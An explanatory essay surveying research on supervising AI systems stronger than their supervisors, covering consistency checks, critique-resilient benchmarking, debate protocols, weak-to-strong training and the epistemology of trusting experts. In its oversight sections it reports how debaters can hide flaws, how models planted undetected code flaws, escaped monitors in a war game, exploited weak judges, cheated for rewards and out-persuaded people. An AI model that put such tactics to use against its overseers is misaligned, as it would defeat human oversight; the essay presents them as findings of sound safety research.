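Newer models still contradict themselves, but how often depends on which rule is tested. According to *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, but 29% of the time it broke the rule that estimates must keep moving in the same direction as some quantity increases. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did extremely well on two simple consistency checks.

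Those two checks compared possible outcomes of the same event, which may be easier to keep consistent than answers to separate questions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) put each question separately to a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the web. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 percentage points (the square root of the average squared error).

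Training a model to forecast real events can make its forecasts more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that this training reduced the profits a bettor could guarantee by exploiting contradictions in the model's forecasts. The reduction was 15% overall, though the model became less consistent about events and their opposites.

Finding a contradiction is much easier than correcting it. Yuan and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. This improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

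### Consistent but wrong

A system can be perfectly consistent and wrong about everything. Suppose it says:

- Paris is east of Berlin.
- Berlin is east of Warsaw.

A system's answers can be false without contradicting each other. If its map of Europe is a mirror image of the real one, it will place Paris east of Warsaw, and asking about more cities will never reveal a contradiction. A consistency check can therefore expose errors, but passing it doesn't show that the answers are correct.

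Anyone who knew that Paris is west of Berlin could immediately notice this system's error. Consistency checks are therefore more useful when they link questions nobody can answer to questions someone can answer.

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could pass three of their ten checks by answering 50% to every question, though passing all ten would be harder. Among the models they tested, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the relationship varied. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For a check on the probabilities of events and their opposites, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where the more consistent models were, if anything, less accurate.

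The researchers attribute part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy to better models being better at both. Adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions didn't reliably improve its accuracy. They warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to pass the checks without becoming more accurate.

Yuan and colleagues had a language model with no special training reconcile contradictory forecasts. It removed every contradiction they measured but made the forecasts about 4% less accurate by the Brier score. A model they trained for the job removed 82 to 90% of the contradictions and improved accuracy by 9%. It could read the reasoning behind each forecast, and without that reasoning the improvement was less than 3%. Most of the gain therefore seems to depend on the evidence behind the forecasts, which the laws of probability alone can't supply.

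### Asking rivals to find the error

A wrong answer that contradicts nothing else may still contain a mistake that someone can point to. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose that AI models look for such mistakes in one another's work. They call the method critique-resilient benchmarking. It is meant for a situation in which one or more of the following are true:

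1. Humans can't reliably write questions that challenge the best models.
2. Humans can't supply an answer key, or verify one that a model proposes.
3. Humans can't judge an answer as a whole.
4. Humans can't tell whether a question is hard or just badly posed.

The method relies on local evidence of error, which a judge can check by looking at a small part of the answer. For example, someone who could never verify a fifty-page proof might still notice a claim on page 12 that every odd number above 1 is prime. She can refute it with the number 9, without understanding the other 49 pages.

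The test works as follows:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
2. All the other models attack them. If a single objection succeeds, the question is out.
3. Another model answers the question or gives up.
4. The model that wrote the question either accepts this answer or alleges a specific error.
5. The two models argue about the allegation, and judges rule on that allegation alone.

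An answer counts as correct if no allegation against it succeeds. The judges are models that aren't involved in the dispute, and humans decide when the models disagree. (AI researchers also study debates of this kind as a way to supervise models.)

Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in all. The other seven models attempted each question, giving 2,464 answers. Only 271 questions survived the attacks, which left 1,897 results that counted. The human judges, who had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science, spent about 90 hours on the work. The researchers ranked the models much as chess players are ranked, treating each attempt as a game between a model and a question.

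In one dispute, an answer had confused two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical operator. The model that wrote it admitted the mistake, and every judge upheld the allegation except GPT-3.5, which voted to reject it while explaining that it was valid.

### How good the ranking is

The ranking largely agreed with the results of AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with a known answer key. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. But four of the models scored 89 to 96% on AIME and the other four scored 6 to 20%. A method that could only separate these two groups, and ordered the models within each at random, would get an average correlation of 0.76. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method can rank the best models, which is what people would need it for.

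Marro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn. The ranking stayed the same with three of them, including GPT-3.5, and only two neighbouring models swapped places with each of the other five. But humans had directly decided only 44 of the disputes over answers, about 2% of the results that counted. If the models replaced humans only in those 44 disputes, even quite bad judges might have left the ranking almost unchanged.

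Better evidence supports the claim that judging a critique is easier than answering a question. The researchers used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as a stand-in for the truth. By that standard, only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers were correct, compared with 95% of its verdicts on critiques. Across all eight models, the range was 16 to 99% for answers and 88 to 96% for verdicts on critiques.

They also checked whether different models' answers to the same question were consistent, using only answers that had survived criticism. GPT-5.4 judged 160 of 3,779 pairs, or about 4%, to be incompatible. If GPT-5.4 was right, at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The rate was 15 to 18% for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs among the four strongest models.

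Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. That may be true, but models also agree when they make the same mistake. Models trained on similar texts could share an error that none of them would criticise.

### Errors that no critic can point to

Surviving criticism only shows that these critics didn't find an error that these judges accepted. The answer could still be wrong if the critics were too weak. Marro and colleagues accept this and consider it an advantage, because anyone can retest old answers with stronger critics. They add that ordinary tests also rely on imperfect stand-ins for the truth, and that their method at least makes this explicit. This is a good reply if stronger critics are available. If the system under test is the strongest available, people may have to wait for a better one before they discover its mistakes.

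The method also requires errors that someone can point to. If an economist forecasts a 70% chance of a recession and the right figure is 40%, her report may contain no false sentence. She may have considered all the right facts and given one of them too much weight. The researchers acknowledge that the method won't work everywhere and leave open whether it could apply to subjects such as ethics or policy. They argue that enough useful subjects meet the requirement, including much of mathematics and programming.

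A correct answer can also lose if critics claim it is too obscure to check in a reasonable time and the judges agree. This rule prevents a model from winning with nonsense that nobody can refute. But a superhuman mathematician who skipped steps that were obvious to her would also lose, so the test partly measures how well a system explains its answers to the judges.

The hardest problem is errors that humans can't see even when a critic points to them. Marro and colleagues say they can't study superhuman systems directly, so they have weak models judge stronger ones as a substitute for humans judging superhuman ones. But humans supplied the verdicts that the weak models had to match. If a critic correctly alleged an error too subtle for any human judge, and both the humans and GPT-3.5 rejected the allegation, the experiment would count GPT-3.5's wrong verdict as correct.

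The researchers reply that people can evaluate an answer without understanding all of it, as long as they can recognise a specific mistake when shown it. They concede that if people can no longer do even that, evaluation will need a fundamentally different approach. Their experiment suggests that quite weak judges can recognise mathematical errors when shown them, if the errors are ones humans can recognise, but it can't show how many other errors there are.

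The ranking also doesn't show whether any of the models is superhuman, because no human answered the questions. If mathematicians answered them under the same rules, a model that ranked above those mathematicians would be superhuman at giving answers that survive these critics and judges.

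## How does this bear on supervising AI systems stronger than their supervisors?

Recognizing that a system is better than you and checking its work are separate abilities. A beginner who has lost a hundred games to a chess program knows that it is the better player, but he can't tell whether its next move is a blunder. A schoolteacher can confirm that a machine has factored 8051 correctly by multiplying 83 by 97, but she learns very little about how capable the machine is. Supervisors mostly need to be able to check work, because they have to decide whether to accept particular answers. A supervisor who knows that a system is right 98% of the time still doesn't know which answers are wrong.

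A judge's mistakes matter even more during training, because developers often reward a model for answers that the judge approves. If the judge keeps approving a certain kind of wrong answer, the model will learn to give that kind of answer more often.

A supervisor also has to judge whether a correct answer serves her aims. Suppose a landlord asks an AI system to draft a lease, and it writes one that is legally flawless but lets the tenant leave without notice. The landlord would have a good reason to reject it. She knows what she wants better than the system does, but she may not foresee what a clause will do. Scalable oversight methods try to replace questions a supervisor can't judge with questions she can.

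### Two advisers instead of one

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI models argue in front of a human judge. People can't always demonstrate what they want from a machine, but they can often recognise it, as with a robot doing a backflip. Debate is meant for harder cases, in which an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice. It works as follows:

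1. Both models receive a question and state their answers.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. One model's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to attack the other's weakest claim.

In one of the paper's examples, two models debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind. By then the judge only has to decide a small point about passports instead of comparing the two destinations as a whole.

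A full justification of either answer would cover every objection, every reply to each objection, and so on. A debate follows only one line of argument through these. If both models argue well, each will choose the line that most weakens its opponent's case, so an answer that holds up would probably have held up against the other lines too. This is also why a debater who changes its answer halfway through loses.

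The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present this as something to test in each setting rather than as a general truth.

### How much a weak judge can settle

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can settle a question far too large for the judge. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below a million, which is two too many. The judge can test whether one number is prime but doesn't have time to test a million. Alice must also say how many of the primes are below 500,000 and how many are above, and her two figures have to add up to her total. At least one of them must be false, since the true figures are 41,538 and 36,960. Bob, her opponent, points to a false one, Alice splits that half in two, and so on. After twenty splits only one number is left, and the judge tests it. For numbers up to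 2^100, there would be about 10^30 candidates but only about a hundred splits.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with ideas from the theory of computation. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Theorists often use this as a rough model of what a limited judge can manage. Let H(*q*, *x*) mean that such a judge, given the question *q* and the statement *x*, says yes. A single unopposed adviser succeeds if

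∃x: H(q, x)

where ∃ means "there is some". The questions that a judge can settle this way form the class NP. They include whether a number has a factor below a given size, because the adviser can supply the factor.

In a debate of two turns, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply *y*:

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y)

where ∀ means "for every". Each further turn adds another "there is some" or "for every". If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, optimal play lets the judge settle every question in PSPACE, the class that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in board games of limited length. Nearly all experts believe that it is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

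A single adviser can convince a judge of claims beyond NP if the judge can ask unpredictable questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that such questioning also covers all of PSPACE, so counting primes doesn't strictly require two advisers. But the proof requires an exact mathematical definition of a correct answer. It fails when correctness depends on human judgements that the judge can ask for but nobody can write as a formula, such as whether a lease is good. Competition between advisers can still work in such cases.

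The judge may not have to read much either. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of times the judge must consult the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Making the question a thousand times longer therefore adds only a fixed number of consultations.

Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". The results assume that both debaters play perfectly, which might take an astronomical amount of computing, so an honest model with realistic resources could lose to a liar. To address this problem, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs little more computing than solving the problem would take, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge decides only a fixed number of small steps, so a person supervising a model that writes contracts would read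 a few sentences whether the contract had ten pages or ten thousand.

The theorem requires the honest debater to be able to write out its whole reasoning in steps that a patient human could check. It doesn't apply to a model that recognises a bad contract by something like intuition and can't spell out the reasons.

The theorem also takes human judgement as its standard of truth. It allows for judgements that vary at random, but if people consistently misjudge a certain kind of step, even a perfect debate will lead them to the wrong conclusion. For example, a judge who is sure that a coin is due to land heads after five tails will rule against the honest debater whenever a dispute comes down to that point.

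### Arguments that hide their flaw

Bob could refute Alice's count of the primes because he could tell which half was wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) discusses cases in which a debater can't tell which part of an argument is wrong. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020 after it arose in experiments.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can run a standard test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. He therefore knows that at least one of Alice's ten claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. Alice may not know which claim is false either. If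 Bob challenges a range at random, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones and he has to guess again, so he will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim.

In this case the judge could run the test for primes. But a model could hide a flaw just as well in a very long program, and there might be no quick test to show that the program was faulty. Critique-resilient benchmarking has the same weakness, because it requires critics to point to a specific error.

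In prover-estimator debate, Alice still breaks her argument into smaller claims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each is to be true, instead of finding the flaw. Alice must then pick a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that claim, and at the end a human judges one small point. Alice's reward grows with the size of Bob's error, but only if she got the direction right.

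In the example, Bob could say that each range has a 10% chance of containing a factor, while remaining certain that one of them does. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is, she will probably pick a range without one, and Bob will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten, he will be off by about one point. So she gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice can't reliably fault, using not too much more computation than she does.

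However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by slightly doubting many small claims, so the guarantee for honest provers covers only stable arguments. If each claim in an argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the argument is ρ-stable when the chance that its conclusion changes is never more than ρ × ε. In the paper's example, two thirds of studies find that a drug works. Overturning that majority would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If each of those studies has a 5% chance of being worthless, the chance of overturning the majority is at most 20%.

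An argument with a thousand essential steps is much less stable. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and no two errors occur together, the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 1,000. Such an argument may be correct, but the method will tend to reject it, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. In mathematics, rejecting correct long proofs would be a serious loss if computers couldn't check many of them in other ways.

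An honest prover is also guaranteed only a small average payoff, at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels at which the argument splits into smaller claims. With ρ at 4 and ten levels, that is about one four-millionth of the maximum payoff in the final round. Training a model on so small a signal could be very hard. An earlier version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the current authors found and corrected the mistake.

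### Sandwiching and weak-to-strong training

These theorems assume ideal debaters, so researchers have also had to test how oversight works in practice. Such tests need a supervisor who is weaker than the system and a way to know whether the supervisor got the right answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get good answers with the model's help, and the researchers compare these with the experts' answers. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried this with question-answering in 2022, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Sandwiching stops working when the model overtakes the experts, because their answers are no longer a reliable standard for judging the results.

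Collin Burns and colleagues used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a stronger model on the weak model's answers, some of which were wrong, and the stronger model outperformed the weak one. This can happen if the stronger model learns the rule the weak model usually follows but not its occasional mistakes, as with the model trained on a tired doctor's readings.

The student may also know things that the teacher doesn't. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models and 15 sets of tasks. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their teachers, which suggests that they combined what both models knew. But such training can't be expected to remove mistakes that teacher and student share. Without an answer key, a supervisor also couldn't tell whether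 the student had surpassed its teacher, or by how much.

### Debates judged by people

Irving and colleagues couldn't test debaters more intelligent than people, so they proposed testing debaters that had more information. In their only formal experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few visible pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. The researchers then had two programs that could see the whole digit take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though the researchers counted an image as a loss if any of the nine false digits won. When the other program didn't have to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest program's share of wins fell to 74.4%.

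Later experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges in these studies were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When human judges went wrong with the single adviser, it was often because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Elasky and colleagues add that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge hadn't seen. Such quotes don't help a judge who has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

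Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges without hiding a text from them. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They recruited non-experts, about half of whom held a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The five experiments with people involved 507 participants.

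The debates raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser, who argued for the right statement in half the sessions, made no significant difference (51.3% to 48.8%). That result would be expected if the adviser were equally convincing whether right or wrong.

The judges improved a lot, but their final accuracy was still low. They had two statements to choose from, so guessing would be right half the time. The percentages fit 53 correct judges out of 92, and if all 92 had guessed, at least 53 would be correct about 9% of the time. The group with a single adviser also started ten points higher, so it had fewer mistakes to correct. If that group had 80 people, as its percentages suggest, the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be luck.

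Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related point that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transferred benefit, but their own statistical test gave no evidence that the rise was more than chance. A weighted vote among several judges looked more promising, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

### Debates judged by weaker models

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI models to do some of the judging. Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they tried this. In one set-up, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though Claude's drop could be due to chance.

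Elasky and colleagues investigated why debate helps some judges and not others. In their version, one model answers a programming problem or a visual puzzle, another agrees or disagrees with the answer, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. Neither debater has to defend a position it rejects. The table shows how much the judge's score rose when it heard from both models rather than only the one that gave the answer. The score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

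| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the debaters' model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
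| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the results for programming, because the first and third pairs have nearly the same gap but debate helped only the first. Elasky and colleagues found that for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections rather than just report them. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The prompt also mattered, since the first pair gained only 7.3 points with a simpler one.

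When debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong answers, which is more harmful in training than rejecting right ones. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. This is a little surprising, because in debate theory a judge can settle harder questions only if the debate has more turns. The tasks may explain the result, since a critic can refute a faulty program by giving one input on which it fails, and the judge can check that without further argument.

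Even if oversight works when the gap in ability is small, it may fail when the gap is large. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success changes with the gap. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it:

- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them.
- In a debate, a judge tries to pick the true side.
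- In a programming game, an inspector looks for a hidden flaw in some code.
- In a war game, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping.

Each model had a general rating, based on people's votes comparing chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for overseeing and for deceiving in each game. The ratings work like those in chess, and the researchers used them to estimate what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised a stronger one still. This works only if supervision succeeds at every step. If each of five steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, all five would succeed only 59% of the time.

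With a gap of 400 rating points and the best number of links, they estimated success rates of 51.7% in the debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the programming game and 9.4% in the war game. Debate's higher rate is misleading, because a judge who tossed a coin would decide half of all debates correctly. The estimates fall as the gap grows.

The trends differed between games. In the main debate test, more capable models were better judges but no better at persuading judges. In the programming game, general ability helped the deceivers more than the inspectors, mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked. When the flaw worked, stronger models were no better than weaker ones at getting it past an inspector.

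Engels and colleagues also tested a simpler game, in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total and the first to reach 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, so a child who knew this and went first would beat a superintelligence. If researchers found a form of oversight with a winning strategy like this for the supervisor, they wouldn't need to match the system's ability. None of the four oversight games is known to have such a strategy.

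These figures are rough. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model with its own reasons to deceive may behave differently. They also assumed that skill at each game keeps rising in a straight line with general ability, and that a failure in one link doesn't affect the others.

### Judges who share mistakes

When AI models judge other AI models, the judges and the models they judge may be wrong on the same questions. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If they instead match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues use a more refined version of this measure that also accounts for whether the models give the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

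Researchers had nine models judge 39 models' answers to more than 8,000 difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble one another by giving the same correct answers. But correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 41%, while Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

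Models from different companies can also be similar, so choosing a judge from another company isn't enough to solve this. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A debate between two such models could fail to expose an error that both make, and a judge prone to the same error wouldn't notice it.

### Judges who can be persuaded

A judge may also believe a false claim because the model that makes it is persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a preprint by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI changed people's attitudes more than elite competitive debaters did. AI also moved attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. It was also better at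 getting people to donate real money to charity.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a single AI adviser. The implications for debate are less clear, because the people in these conversations heard from only one side. Debate's supporters hope that when two models are equally persuasive, the one arguing for the truth will win. This may fail if a false claim is easier to believe. Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments by whether they already agree with the conclusion, and suggested using several judges or training people to judge better.

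Carro and colleagues found some support for this worry. In panels of similar judges, those who started out right but in the minority gave up their answer more often than those who started out wrong corrected theirs. The reverse was true in more diverse panels, so it may help to choose judges who differ from one another.

Training could make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for winning debates may learn any tactic that wins. Carro and colleagues cite two training studies from 2026. In one, training with a weak AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, models trained through debate were less likely to win rewards by cheating than models trained with an ordinary AI judge.

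### When there is no small point to settle

Debate works best when a dispute comes down to something the judge can check. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper about teaching university mathematics, Osano (2026) calls a check bounded if someone can do it with little effort and without redoing the work. For example, a student can substitute a proposed solution into an equation and see whether the two sides are equal. Other checks are unbounded, such as deciding whether a population will keep growing exponentially or level off. Osano argues that verification here "collapses back into full competence", so only a person who could have done the work can check it.

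Even when a stronger system's work is hard to check, people can sometimes create an easier check, for example by translating a long proof into Lean so that a computer can verify it. Similarly, if two AI models are debating whether the fish population in a pond will keep growing, one might point out that the pond has food for only 500 fish. The judge could confirm that and reject endless growth without knowing how to model a population.

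Osano's argument is more convincing when an answer depends on weighing many considerations, none of them decisive. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it. They acknowledge that people often find such arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments can show whether their suggestion would work.

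A bounded check can also fail, either because it passes a false claim or because a person carries it out wrongly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on the rates of both errors. Suppose a check passes 10% of false claims when done correctly, and people make a mistake in 5% of checks. A false claim will then survive one check at most 15% of the time. It will survive three independent checks at most about 0.3% of the time, but three checks by the same tired person wouldn't be independent.

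Supervisors may also lose the skills they need. Osano cites an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students, in which access to an AI tutor improved practice results but lowered marks in a later exam taken without it. A tutor that gave hints instead of answers didn't lower exam marks. This was a single short study of students, but people who supervise AI systems could lose practice in the same way if the systems do all the work that once taught them to spot mistakes.

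### Experiments with known answers

In all these experiments, the researchers already knew the right answers or could compute them. Elasky and colleagues chose tasks that a program could mark, and Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves. Nobody has an answer key for questions beyond all human knowledge, so nobody has measured how often debate leads a judge to the truth on them, and any claim about that rate is an extrapolation.

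There is some reason to extrapolate from experiments in which the experimenter knows the answer to questions that nobody can answer. The judge doesn't know the answer in either case. If debate helps judges with questions they couldn't have answered alone, it doesn't obviously matter that someone else could have answered them.

But questions that nobody can answer may require longer arguments and less familiar concepts than the questions used in experiments so far, giving debaters more places to hide a flaw. The debaters would also be more capable than any that researchers have tested, and perhaps more persuasive. In current experiments, the model that defends the truth can often draw on what people have already written about it. A model defending a truth that no human has discovered would have no such help, and its claims might sound less plausible than a familiar mistake.

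Researchers could test part of this with questions that will be answered later. For example, before anyone has checked manuscripts like the 722 that OpenAI released, two models could debate whether each proof is sound, and human judges could record their verdicts. Researchers could later compare those verdicts with what mathematicians and proof checkers found. The judges would be ruling on questions that nobody could answer at the time, although the test would leave out questions that nobody can ever check.

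## When is it reasonable to defer to a reasoner one cannot follow?

If nobody can check a machine's answer, people have to decide whether to trust it. They already make this kind of decision about other people. Most of us believe smoking causes lung cancer without having read the studies, and few of us could judge them if we did. Philosophers call this relying on testimony, and much of what they have written about it also applies to machines.

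### Believing on an expert's word

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it. Having good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it is enough. This holds even if the layperson hasn't done the research, could never learn to do it, and wouldn't understand the expert's evidence. Hardwig says he may lack the mathematical ability to grasp the evidence for relativity, but thinks his belief in it is still rational.

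His main argument is that if people could rationally believe only what they had verified themselves, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be. He considers this absurd and concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is good.

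Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. They spent about 50 person-years preparing the equipment and another 50 collecting the data, then searched more than two million pictures and found 47 relevant events. None of them could have done this alone, and many wouldn't have known where a given number in the paper came from.

Hardwig says that people can't rationally defer if they have no way to find out who the experts are, and that they may refuse to defer to an expert who is lying or has a stake in the answer. He adds that bias matters less among equals, who can test one another's arguments and will detect it. If a machine reasoned better than every human, we would all be laypeople, and it would have no human equals to catch its mistakes.

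### What a layperson can go on

Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), objected that Hardwig made trust in experts sound blind. He asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, a problem he traced back to Plato's *Charmides*, and listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts offer
- the agreement of other experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials
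- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Novices can seldom judge an expert's arguments directly, because the arguments rest on claims only specialists can assess. Goldman thought novices could sometimes judge them indirectly. If one expert answers every point her rival makes and the rival never answers hers, the best explanation may be that she knows more. But he warned that people can learn to sound well informed. That warning matters more with machines that can out-argue elite debaters. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) adds that people may credit a model with superior cognition because it displays its reasoning step by step. Arguments remain useful mainly when a dispute depends on a point people can check for themselves.

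Agreement counts only as far as the witnesses are independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so that a thousand of them add nothing to his word. Suppose an adviser endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If you start out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false, her endorsement should raise your confidence to 90%. How much a second adviser's agreement adds depends on the ratio

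P(second agrees, given that the first agrees and the claim is true) / P(second agrees, given that the first agrees and the claim is false)

If the second adviser is equally reliable and judges independently, the ratio is 9, and your confidence should rise to about 99%. If she copies the first adviser, or agrees with the first 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 1 and your confidence should stay at 90%. If she agrees 95% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, your confidence should rise only to about 93%.

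When human experts can't follow a machine's reasoning, their agreement with it adds little evidence, much as a guru's followers add little by agreeing with him, unless the experts reached the same conclusion in some other way. Other machines might be able to follow the reasoning, but AI models make many of the same mistakes, so agreement among a hundred models may be little better evidence than one model's answer.

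Credentials show that people who already know a subject have examined a newcomer. Examiners could certify that a machine knows everything in the medical curriculum, but not that it is right when it departs from the curriculum. Another machine could examine it, but someone would then have to show that that machine was a good judge. For human experts, Goldman suggests verifying a few by their track records and letting them train and vouch for others, so credentials would ultimately depend on somebody's track record.

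To show that interests matter, Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs. Of the studies that nonprofit organisations sponsored, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies sponsored. Some evidence of this kind is still available for a superhuman machine, because people can find out who profits from its advice and what its developers rewarded in training. If the developers rewarded answers that users liked, users should be suspicious of answers they like. But it is much harder to find out whether a machine has aims of its own, so a lack of visible bias is only weak evidence that it is unbiased.

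### Why track record does most of the work

Goldman argues that novices can use an expert's track record, even if they couldn't judge her answers when she gave them, because a claim that is beyond novices at one time can be obvious to them later. His example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an expert could say so today, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether she was right.

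Luck is a poor explanation for an expert's repeated success, especially when each question has thousands of possible answers. A novice can infer that the expert has some knowledge or method he lacks, without knowing what it is. This is why track record remains more useful than the other four kinds of evidence when the expert is a machine whose reasoning nobody can follow.

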